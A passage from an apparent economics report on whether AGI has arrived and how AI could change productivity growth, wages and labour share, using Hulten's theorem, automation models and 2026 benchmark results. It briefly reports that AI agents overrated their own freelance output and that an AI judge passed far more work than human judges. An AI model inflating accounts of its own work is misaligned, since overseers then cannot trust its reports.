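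Notes are a partial substitute for learning. An AI bookkeeper could write down that a client always pays late and read the note next year. Patel's biologist would find it much harder to write down how to recognise a macrophage on slides prepared in one laboratory.

Much of what an employee knows about an organisation is never written down. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* claims that AGI is here but concedes that present models fall short in this area, because they do not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build the shared context that a colleague has. The best attempts to measure this shortfall are a real café and a real shop, described in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The same piece treats the difference between clean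 and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

ORGWorld tests the reliability of 18 models over a longer stretch of work. Each model works through simulated nine-hour workdays in which its duties change and it must follow an organisation's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 models stayed below 20 percent. If failures were independent from day to day, Fable 5.2 would complete a five-day week about one time in six. An employer might forgive some of those failures, as employers forgive people, but would need someone to notice them.

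AI is further behind in physical work, and the evidence is thinner. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That is fast progress, but the test is a simulation, without worn parts, spilled liquid or customers in the way, so the score cannot establish that a robot would pass even one of the real tasks required for AGI that includes physical work. Claims about general-purpose robots are still largely about the future. In TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to power robots such as Tesla's humanoid Optimus, and describes Elon Musk's companies as on track to do it.

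### Ten tasks of a freelance designer

Averages don't show what this means for one occupation, so the table takes the example of a freelance designer who makes advertising material for small firms. "Alone" means that judges have accepted an AI's unaided work on such a task as equal to a professional's, though not every time. "With checking" means that an AI does the task but a person should look over the result. As evidence for the office tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists them among the things the model can do and reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, which is low enough that a person should check the work.

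| Task | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a logo or still advertisement | Alone | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Merge a voice-over with opening and closing music | Alone | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Program an interactive chart | Alone | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Research a client's market and summarise it | With checking | OpenAI |
| Build a website and test its pages | With checking | OpenAI |
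| Update customer records and the calendar | With checking | OpenAI |
| Animate a 60-second advertisement | Not done | Center for AI Safety (July, Fable 5) |
| Model a ring in 3D and render it | Not done | Center for AI Safety (July, Fable 5) |
| Negotiate changes to the brief with the client | Not done | Forrester |
| Photograph the client's premises | Not done | Mazeika and colleagues, who exclude it as physical work |

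If each task took the same time and checking took a quarter as long as doing, the designer would need 4.75 hours for work that used to take 10, and output per hour would roughly double. The marks for animation and 3D modelling are the most likely to be out of date, because they describe Fable 5, and Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for 3D and motion. If both tasks were marked "with checking", the same work would take 3.25 hours and output per hour would roughly triple. The client meeting and the photography would then take up most of that time.

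### Another tool, or something different in kind

For most of the designer's tasks, then, present AI behaves like a tool. It works from a person's specification, and a person decides whether the result is good enough. The central point of Synthetic Minds' *Retiring “AGI”* is that a language model acts only when someone connects it to other software, grants it permissions and gives it a goal. Without that setup, it only turns text into text. The Remote Labor Index fits this description. Even its testers added an AI critic, because the working agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output.

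Test scores also overstate the practical value of AI systems. Hong and colleagues explain that test designers often base difficulty on what earlier AI could do rather than on what people can do, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade.

The argument about goals and permissions is weaker than it appears, because employees also act on other people's instructions. The economic effect depends on how much work one instruction can cover, and that amount is growing. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. The need for context and checking is better evidence that AI is another wave of automation, because people still have to do the work that AI cannot yet finish.

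The opposing case begins with the generality of language models. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, observes that engineers trained every earlier landmark AI for a particular purpose, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Language models acquired abilities far beyond the purpose of their training. Mazeika and colleagues make a related economic argument. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs they retrained for, whereas an AI with general cognitive skills might be able to do those jobs too.

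If that is right, progress should appear in many tasks at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this with more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. They found that abilities mostly improved continuously and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few tasks. The sample contains only work that a language model could attempt in text, so it cannot show that the improvement extends to the rest of the economy. In Anthropic's results, which cover a wider range of tasks, Fable 5.2 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on every test listed for both, from chart reading and office work to simulated robotics.

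The harder part of the case concerns the new tasks that the automation-wave claim predicts people will move to. Present AI is creating some, mainly directing AI and checking its output. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, frames the question as a contest between AI's expanding abilities and the expanding range of work at which people keep a comparative advantage.

So far the evidence is mixed. AI agents already direct other agents, and an AI critic improved the freelance projects. But the AI judge passed almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as human judges did, so it could not be trusted with the final check. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours than other projects, and required new combinations of skills. People are therefore still getting the new work, as the automation-wave claim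 predicts. The threshold claim predicts that AI will take over each new kind of work sooner than the last. A forecaster could test this by recording when each new task appears and when AI first does it to a professional standard.

### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

In January 2026, before Brockman and Huang announced AGI, the investment firm Sequoia Capital declared that "long-horizon agents are functionally AGI", as Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* reports. Long-horizon agents are AI systems that work through long tasks, and Sequoia relied on a trend in which the length of task they can complete doubles about every seven months. The Remote Labor Index weakens that argument for work outside coding, where the length of a project does not predict whether AI will succeed.

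Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks later made a more careful claim in *Nature*. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises their argument that human-level machine intelligence has arrived by any reasonable criteria. They define general intelligence as breadth and depth of ability, without requiring perfection or universality. Their argument has some force, since no person is competent at everything and the results in mathematics and physics show depth. Andreessen said in the middle of the year that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Forrester concluded that AGI was here but "barely competent", and pointed out that it had published its definition 13 months before.

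Some of the replies challenge the tests. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was part of the excitement in September, but MindStudio reports that the test's organisers called the result a real advance in interactive reasoning and cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence. Other replies challenge the standard. A commenter on the forum post *AGI is here* argues that an AI is narrow, however impressive it is elsewhere, if there is any computer task that a typical person can do and it cannot. That standard is too strict for economics, because a firm would hardly care about one odd failure, although it would care a great deal about failure at a task its staff do every day.

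In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it remains well below human ability at some important part of many tasks. He also notes that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

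Much of this dispute is about what "AGI" should mean. Chen and his co-authors can be right about breadth and depth even if a system fails more than half of a set of freelance projects. As of December 2026, however, no system meets the definition of cognitive AGI used in this report. The score on the Remote Labor Index is 41 percent, up from 2.5 percent fourteen months earlier, and Epoch found that no model met its standard for an employee. Both results are too far below the 95 percent threshold for differences between the tests to explain the gap.

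## Estimating growth if AI is another wave of automation

Current AI can do part of the work in many jobs but all of it in very few. Economists have a standard method for estimating the economic gains from this kind of automation, and many published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use some version of it. The method has only four inputs, so it is easy to see which of them makes an estimate high or low.

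### Hulten's theorem

The method comes from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the task's share of the economy multiplied by the fall in its cost.

In the accounting firm, entering receipts takes half of all working hours. If every hour costs the same, the firm spends $200,000 of its $400,000 wage bill on this task. Software that cuts this cost by 40 percent saves $80,000, or 13 percent of the firm's $600,000 output. If firms like this one made up 1 percent of the economy, total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by 0.13 percent. This estimate hardly depends on where the freed hours go, because in a competitive economy an hour of work is worth about the same in any use.

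For AI, economists usually write the sum as

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour share

The labour share is there because AI saves labour costs, which are only part of the cost of producing anything.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out its four inputs:

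1. **Tasks exposed.** Researchers rated which tasks language models could speed up considerably. These tasks account for 19.9 percent of GDP.
2. **Share worth automating.** A study of computer vision found that US firms would save money by using it in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Applying that figure to all AI leaves 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. **Saving per task.** One experiment found that AI raised productivity by 40 percent in writing tasks, and another found a gain of 14 percent in customer service. The average is 27 percent.
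4. **Labour share.** For the exposed tasks, this is 0.57.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.70 percent. Acemoglu's result is 0.66 percent over ten years, and a labour share of 0.53 would explain the difference. The gain is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to detect in the national accounts.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimated gain to below 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Harder tasks, such as advising a client whose business is failing, depend much more on context, and people may disagree for years about whether the advice was good. The estimate would fall by this much if, for example, a little over a quarter of the exposed work were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on it as on easy work.

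The 23 percent figure is the weakest input because it covers only one kind of AI at one year's prices, and the estimate holds it constant for a decade in which computing will almost certainly get cheaper.

### What Aghion and Bunel changed

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and labour share but changed the other three inputs. Multiplying the four inputs (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57) gives 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result.

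The largest change is in exposure, which rises from 19.9 to 60 percent and triples the growth estimate by itself. The higher figure comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. It is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. Another study they cite rated tasks and found only 18.5 percent exposure in advanced countries.

They have a better case for raising the share worth automating from 23 to 50 percent. The computer-vision study also calculated how that share would grow as costs fell. If computing costs keep falling at their recent rate of 22 percent a year, it reaches about half within ten years. They raise the saving per task to 40 percent by including an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrowly defined.

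Aghion and Bunel get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by combining the lowest and highest values they found for each input. They also estimate from historical comparisons that AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the boost from electricity in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 if it matched the American digital boom around 2000. These comparisons assume that AI resembles those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

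Later estimates by the same method fall within the range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up the gains across 65 American industries and estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

### The sum with inputs from 2026

People have now used AI at work for several years, so better inputs are available. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) collects a set for mid-2026. Weighted by working time, about 14 percent of the economy's tasks show significant use of Anthropic's Claude, with assistive use counted at half. On those tasks, people use AI about 10 percent of the time. AI raises productivity by 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, the unit that suits Hulten's formula. A log gain of 0.35 means a 30 percent fall in cost.

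With a labour share of 0.60, the gain since 2024 is 0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35, or about 0.3 percent of TFP.

A forecast for 2036 needs larger numbers. The low case below assumes that AI never spreads beyond the tasks it already affects, but that people come to use it half the times they do those tasks. The central case assumes that AI affects 50 percent of tasks. That is near the top of what researchers have rated as feasible for language models, but AI has improved a lot since they made those ratings. The high case includes all office, professional, managerial and sales work, which employs 62 percent of US workers, and uses Aghion and Bunel's highest figure for the share worth automating.

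| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | 2026, low | 2026, central | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Share done with AI | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Saving per task | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 13% |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

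The central case adds about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth, even after subtracting the 0.3 percent that has already happened. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat less than Aghion and Bunel's.

The least certain input is the share of work done with AI. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that 56.1 percent of businesses in an index of company spending paid for AI tools in August. The formula should not use that number, because a firm counts as a user even if its staff use AI on one task in fifty. The 10 percent figure allows for this, but it is a judgement based on surveys of firms, not a direct measurement.

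### Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points

Anthropic used Hulten's theorem to estimate that AI could add 1.8 points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. It had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took with AI. The typical estimated time saving was about 80 percent. The researchers weighted each task by the time and wages that go into it and assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They also assumed that AI stops improving but the whole economy adopts it within the ten years.

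The figure is not directly comparable with the ones above because labour productivity, unlike TFP, includes the effect of the extra equipment that firms buy when a technology makes investment worthwhile. Anthropic converts it to TFP by multiplying by the labour share, which turns 1.8 points into about 1.1. By the same conversion, the central case of 0.5 points of TFP is equivalent to about 0.8 points of labour productivity.

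Most of the remaining gap comes from the saving per task. Someone who finishes in a fifth of the time has a log gain of 1.6, more than four times the 0.35 in the central case. At that rate, AI needs to affect only about 11 percent of all paid work to produce Anthropic's result. But the conversations do not show how long people spent checking or correcting the output. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that controlled experiments usually found smaller time savings, such as 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and sometimes a loss. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, based their lower range on field trials and results at leading firms.

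In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation and multiplied each saving by the rate at which Claude succeeded at the task. The estimate fell to 1.2 points a year for conversations in its chat product and to 1.0 for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. These are equivalent to about 0.7 and 0.6 points of TFP growth. Both are close to the central case, but partly by luck, because Anthropic assumes large savings on a little work while the central case assumes modest savings on a lot of it.

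The added investment makes the effect on GDP larger than the effect on TFP. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent by 2030 but GDP by 8.3 percent. If the same ratio held in the central case, AI would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth. Growth would then be around 3.5 percent, remarkable for the United States but far below any author's threshold for explosive growth.

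### The record of 2 percent growth

All of these forecasts add AI's contribution to a baseline, usually about 2 percent. The baseline looks very safe. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that US growth has been stable at roughly that rate for 150 years, enough to multiply income per person almost twentyfold. In that time, Americans adopted electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet. Several of these spread through the whole economy and made research more productive. Yet Jones observes that none of them seems to have raised the long-run growth rate (quoted in Conversable Economist).

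The simplest interpretation of this record supports the automation-wave claim. Jones offers another, in which the great inventions only kept growth from falling. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so an economy might need something as important as electricity every few decades just to stay at 2 percent. AI could be the latest such invention. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

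His suggestion changes how a forecaster should use the estimates. A gain of half a percentage point from AI is relative to what growth would have been without it. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 2 percent, AI raises it to 2.5 percent. If growth would have slipped to 1.5 percent, AI keeps it at 2 percent, and a reader of the GDP figures could wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. Historical data can't establish which baseline is right, because they don't show how the American economy would have grown without its inventions.

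The record is also weaker evidence about AGI than about today's AI, because every technology on the list left most work to people. Jones himself thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth.

### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read medical scans better than doctors. Jones reports that ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more.

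Hinton was largely right about the software. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assessed the risk in each image, and one radiologist read most of the low-risk ones. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer, a cancer research news site.

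This is a large saving on a central task, but people still read the scans. Part of the saving depends on Sweden's practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads it, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Anthropic found that Claude does well at radiologists' two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports, but cannot do their hands-on and administrative work. Even for checking diagnostic images, Anthropic estimates that AI saves only 20 percent of the time, probably because experts are already quick.

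Employment can still grow when AI automates part of a job. Suppose reading scans takes half of a hospital radiologist's time and AI cuts reading time by 44 percent. The time per patient falls by 22 percent, so each radiologist can see 28 percent more patients. If cheaper and faster scans lead doctors to order 40 percent more of them, the hospital has to hire more radiologists. The radiologists' remaining work now limits how many patients the hospital can see, which is one reason their pay can rise.

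Jones argues more generally that automating three-quarters of the tasks in a job can raise wages, because the worker becomes more productive at the rest. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole task they are paid for. Radiology is therefore good evidence that a profession can survive a machine that beats people at its main task, but not that it would survive one that could also talk to the patient, perform the biopsy and run the department.

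### How new tasks offset displacement

People who lose tasks to machines can also move to work that did not exist before. Economists call the loss displacement and the creation of new work for people reinstatement. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but that from 1987 to 2017 the economy created only about half as many tasks as it automated.

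The ratio matters a great deal to workers. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI is used in 12 percent of all work and does three-quarters of that by itself, so it takes over 9 percent of the work people used to do.

| New tasks per automated task | Net loss of human work by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in 1947–87) | 0% |
| 0.5 (as in 1987–2017) | 4.5% |
| 0.25 (the scenario's assumption) | 6.75% |
| 0 | 9% |

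New tasks do not appear in Hulten's sum. The TFP gain depends only on how much cheaper the work becomes, whether a machine does it alone or helps a person. Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, changes their share of income. When a firm automates a task, all the wages for that task go to the owners of machines, even if the firm saves only 5 percent. If there are few new tasks and capital is scarce, average wages can fall while productivity rises slightly, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so automation".

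The ratio also helps distinguish the two claims. It should stay near its historical range of 0.5 to 1 if AI is another wave of automation, and approach zero if the threshold claim is right. The decline after 1987 came long before language models, so a ratio somewhat below 0.5 would not by itself indicate AGI.

### Where the method fails

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If AI cut its cost by 99 percent, the log gain would be 4.6 and the formula would give a 9 percent rise in TFP. A cut of 99.99 percent would give 18 percent, and as the cost approached zero, the estimate would grow without limit. The actual gain would be limited because people have only so much use for software and other inputs would constrain output.

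The error is small for moderate savings. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, the formula gives 3.2 percent and the exact solution gives 2.9 percent. The error is larger in Anthropic's estimate because an 80 percent saving is large. If AI cut the time for 11 percent of all work by 80 percent and nobody wanted more of that work, total hours would fall by about 9 percent. Output per hour would then rise by about 1 percentage point a year, compared with 1.8 in the original calculation.

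The formula also gives the total gain but not how quickly it arrives. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects half of all tasks by 2030, people use it for 60 percent of the instances of those tasks, and the log gain reaches 0.80. The formula then gives a TFP gain of about 14 percent, close to the high case in the table above. But most of that gain arrives in under four years instead of ten, along with a great deal of investment, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. A forecaster who predicts low growth therefore has to defend the assumption of slow adoption as much as the assumption of small savings.

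The calculation is also limited by its fixed list of tasks. It values today's work at lower cost, but leaves out products that do not exist yet and the gains from reorganising a business around a new technology. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and an estimate made in 1900 from the cost of lighting and turning shafts would have left out the assembly line. Leaving out reorganisation can also make an estimate too high, since firms may spend heavily on it before they get anything back.

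Finally, the method leaves out AI's use in research, which could keep growth higher even after the one-time gain from cheaper production ends. Aghion and Bunel expect this permanent effect, but they exclude it from their 0.68-point estimate because they have no reliable way to measure it.

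## Estimating growth if AI can do all work

Hulten's method assumes that people keep doing whatever machines cannot. Once machines can do everything, including physical work, growth has to be estimated differently. Labour then no longer takes twenty years to produce. The economy can build every input to production except natural resources, so the main constraint on growth disappears.

### Why more machines stop helping

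A second computer on every desk would do little for the accounting firm, because its six people can each use only one. Economists describe this with a production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. The exponent α is about one third in a modern economy, so doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. The next doubling adds another 26 percent but takes twice as many new machines, and more machines wear out each year. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless productivity or the workforce increases.

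Aghion, Jones and Jones use a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira to show how automation changes the effect of adding capital. In the model, if machines did nine-tenths of all tasks, doubling capital would raise output by 87 percent. If they did every task, output would no longer depend on labour, and doubling capital would double output however many machines there already were.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against such an acceleration, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that these arguments do not decisively rule out growth about ten times as fast as today's. They call that outcome plausible, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast.

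### 100 million AI workers

To put numbers into the production function, Cunningham imagines 100 million AGIs in the United States, each equal to one human worker, and doubles their number every year. Labour's exponent is two-thirds, so once almost all workers are AIs, each doubling multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a 59 percent increase, even with no extra capital. His draft post gives one third, apparently because he used capital's exponent instead of labour's.

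The early doublings add much less, because about 170 million people already work in the United States. The first 100 million AIs bring the workforce to 270 million and raise output by 36 percent. The first doubling brings the workforce to 370 million, which increases labour by 37 percent but output by only 23 percent.

In the last column of the table, capital can grow too. The calculation assumes that capital starts at three times annual output, a quarter of output goes into new capital, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and productivity stays the same.

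| Years after arrival | AI workers | Growth that year, capital fixed | Growth that year, capital growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 400 million | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 800 million | 43% | 48% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% | 66% |
| 10 | 102 billion | 59% | 92% |

Cunningham expects output to be doubling roughly every year "pretty soon", once capital catches up. At an ordinary saving rate, capital would take about ten years to catch up. This delay hardly weakens his argument, since output would still be nine times its original level after five years.

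A bigger weakness is that he assumes the doubling of AI workers instead of deriving it. AI workers run on chips, and physical work also needs robots. Factories have to make both, so the number of AI workers depends on how fast the economy can build capital. A calculation of full automation should therefore count AI workers as part of the capital stock.

### When machines build the machines

Suppose the owner of the accounting firm now runs fully automated branches, each producing $600,000 a year. If a branch needs $1.8 million of buildings and equipment, each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar a year. Each year the owner saves a quarter of the branch's income, or $150,000, and spends $90,000 of that replacing the 5 percent of capital that wears out. The remaining $60,000 expands the business by 3.3 percent. If a branch needs only $600,000 of capital, replacements cost $30,000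 and the other $120,000 expands the business by 20 percent.

The same sum works for a whole economy in which neither human labour nor any natural resource limits output. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, derives it as

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|
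| 0.20 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.50 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 45% |

Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if machines can make more machines cheaply or people save far more than they do now. Growth of 3.3 percent would look ordinary in the statistics, but it could continue without new inventions or additional workers, which is not true of growth in any economy today.

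Latham-Proença uses 18 percent as the growth rate under full automation, a figure from simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In those simulations, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, 10 percent of capital wears out annually and the economy invests 56 percent of its output. With 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the same growth would require 0.92 units of output per unit of capital. Latham-Proença has no credible estimate of this ratio for a capital stock of robots, data centres, power stations and mines. In the United States today it is roughly one third if capital includes houses and roads, but people help to produce that output. Replacing them with robots and computers would add to the capital and lower the ratio, while running machines through the night would raise it.

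*The AI industrial explosion*, a May 2026 online analysis, uses data on what 398 American industries buy from one another and how much equipment each uses to estimate how fast machines could reproduce. It assumes that computing replaces every worker, with robots added for physical work at $30,000 per robot body, and that production shifts towards machinery, metals and other things a growing economy needs. If the economy reinvested everything, it would double every 1.2 years with factories running at emergency capacity, or every nine months with them running all the time. If some output went to consumption, the doubling times would be 2.2 and 1.2 years, or roughly 40 to 80 percent growth a year.

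The result depends far more on how much people save than on the price of robots. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, an economy that reinvested everything would still double in just over two years at today's factory hours. The figures that include consumption assume that people save about half of the economy's net output. If they saved a quarter, the economy would grow by about 7 to 11 percent a year under the growth formula, depending on depreciation, instead of doubling in 1.2 years. The analysis also assumes that robots as capable as people already exist, which is the part of AGI with the least evidence.

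*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a simpler example. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years. A country that reinvested less than another could fall behind. *The AI industrial explosion* compares two countries that start at the same size and could double their output every ten months by reinvesting all of it. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

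An economy might also stop short of full automation. In Latham-Proença's calculator, growth reaches 12.1 percent if machines take over three-quarters of the tasks people now do, and 7.7 percent if they take over half. These figures come from a smooth curve between 2 and 18 percent, not from evidence, and the tasks people still do could keep growth well below them.

### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

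Restrepo asks what happens to output and wages when computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too, and if it doesn't expand, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays within limits. This kind might include crafts, literature and hospitality, and Restrepo suggests it could also include academic economics.

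He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone delivered goods while machines produced more and more of everything else, the value of a delivery would keep rising until it was worth using computers for deliveries too. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where their wages are so low that computing is more valuable elsewhere.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

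Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive, but afterwards their contributions only add up. Someone whose work would take ten units of computing to replace then earns what ten units produce, and can't earn more because an employer would buy the computing instead.

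If Q equals H, people produce half of the output and the labour share is 50 percent. After ten more doublings of Q, output is about 500 times as large and wages are unchanged, so they make up only 0.1 percent of income. As Q keeps growing, the labour share tends to zero, even though nobody's pay falls. Partial automation has a much milder effect. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

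Output in Restrepo's model grows as fast as computing power, and faster if computers also do research. The model explains who would earn the income, but it takes the growth of computing power as given, so estimating how quickly an economy could build the computers still requires the growth formula.

The model also describes two paths to full automation. If algorithms are ready but computing is scarce, firms automate work gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for algorithms, people whose skills are still scarce earn a premium, then lose it suddenly when a program can do the last of their tasks.

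### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. People could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to, so their total wages can't fall below what they would earn there. Some workers could still earn less than before. The proof requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce inputs, because otherwise people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for land and energy.

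An essay from Epoch AI argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, depending on those other inputs. An employer pays a worker what one more worker adds to output. If AI workers multiply faster than railways, factories and other equipment, each additional worker adds less to output, so wages fall. In Cunningham's experiment with growing capital, wages would fall to 46 percent of their original level after five years and eventually settle at about 28 percent. That would be a disaster for most households, but the average American worker would still earn more than subsistence.

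The essay's long-run argument relies on land and energy. Technical progress could keep wages up for many years, but it must eventually slow, since even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. AIs would then compete with farms for land and power, and food would become expensive. If all workers were human, starvation would shrink the workforce until wages recovered, but with AI workers the wage could keep falling to the cost of running an AI, which might be less than that of feeding a person.

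Comparative advantage does not prevent wages from falling below subsistence. It implies that people can gain from trading with AIs, but the gain may be too small to live on. The essay gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These probabilities are guesses and don't follow from the essay's argument, which only explains how wages could fall that far.

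Restrepo and the essay disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo notes that if land is scarce, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. Wages could therefore collapse while landowners became rich. The essay points out that people could also live on dividends or government payments, so low wages would not have to mean poverty. Whether low wages did lead to poverty would depend on who owned the land and the machines.

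### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook model can produce an AI growth explosion. They doubt that it will happen in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and they have money on growth staying below 15 percent through 2033. Growth above 10 percent, they argue, would require all of the following:

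1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and do not shift their money to things that stay scarce, such as personal services or raw materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

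The fifth assumption is stronger than the theory requires. *The AI industrial explosion* includes no technical progress beyond automation and still finds that the economy would double every year or two. But faster technical progress would matter much more without full automation. The growth formula gives a way to judge the assumptions about buyers, cyberattacks and raw materials.

### Who would buy the output

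*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass automation would make the economy decline because people who depend on jobs "are the same individuals who buy the products produced". A reader of *The AI industrial explosion* wondered who would buy a car every other day. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) complains more broadly that economists study how much AI could raise productivity but seldom ask what the extra productivity would be for.

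The usual reply is that income doesn't disappear when wages do. The income from a machine goes to its owner, who can spend or invest it, and a new factory counts toward GDP just as a new car does. Another commenter answered the question about cars by saying that factories can keep building factories and that an arms race has no natural limit. The first reader objected, with some justification, that this was no longer ordinary economics. At 20 percent annual growth, consumption would rise fifteenfold in 15 years, and owners would have to want that much or have some other reason to keep building.

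Korinek and Suh's model makes it possible to estimate how much this matters:

growth = (output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) / η

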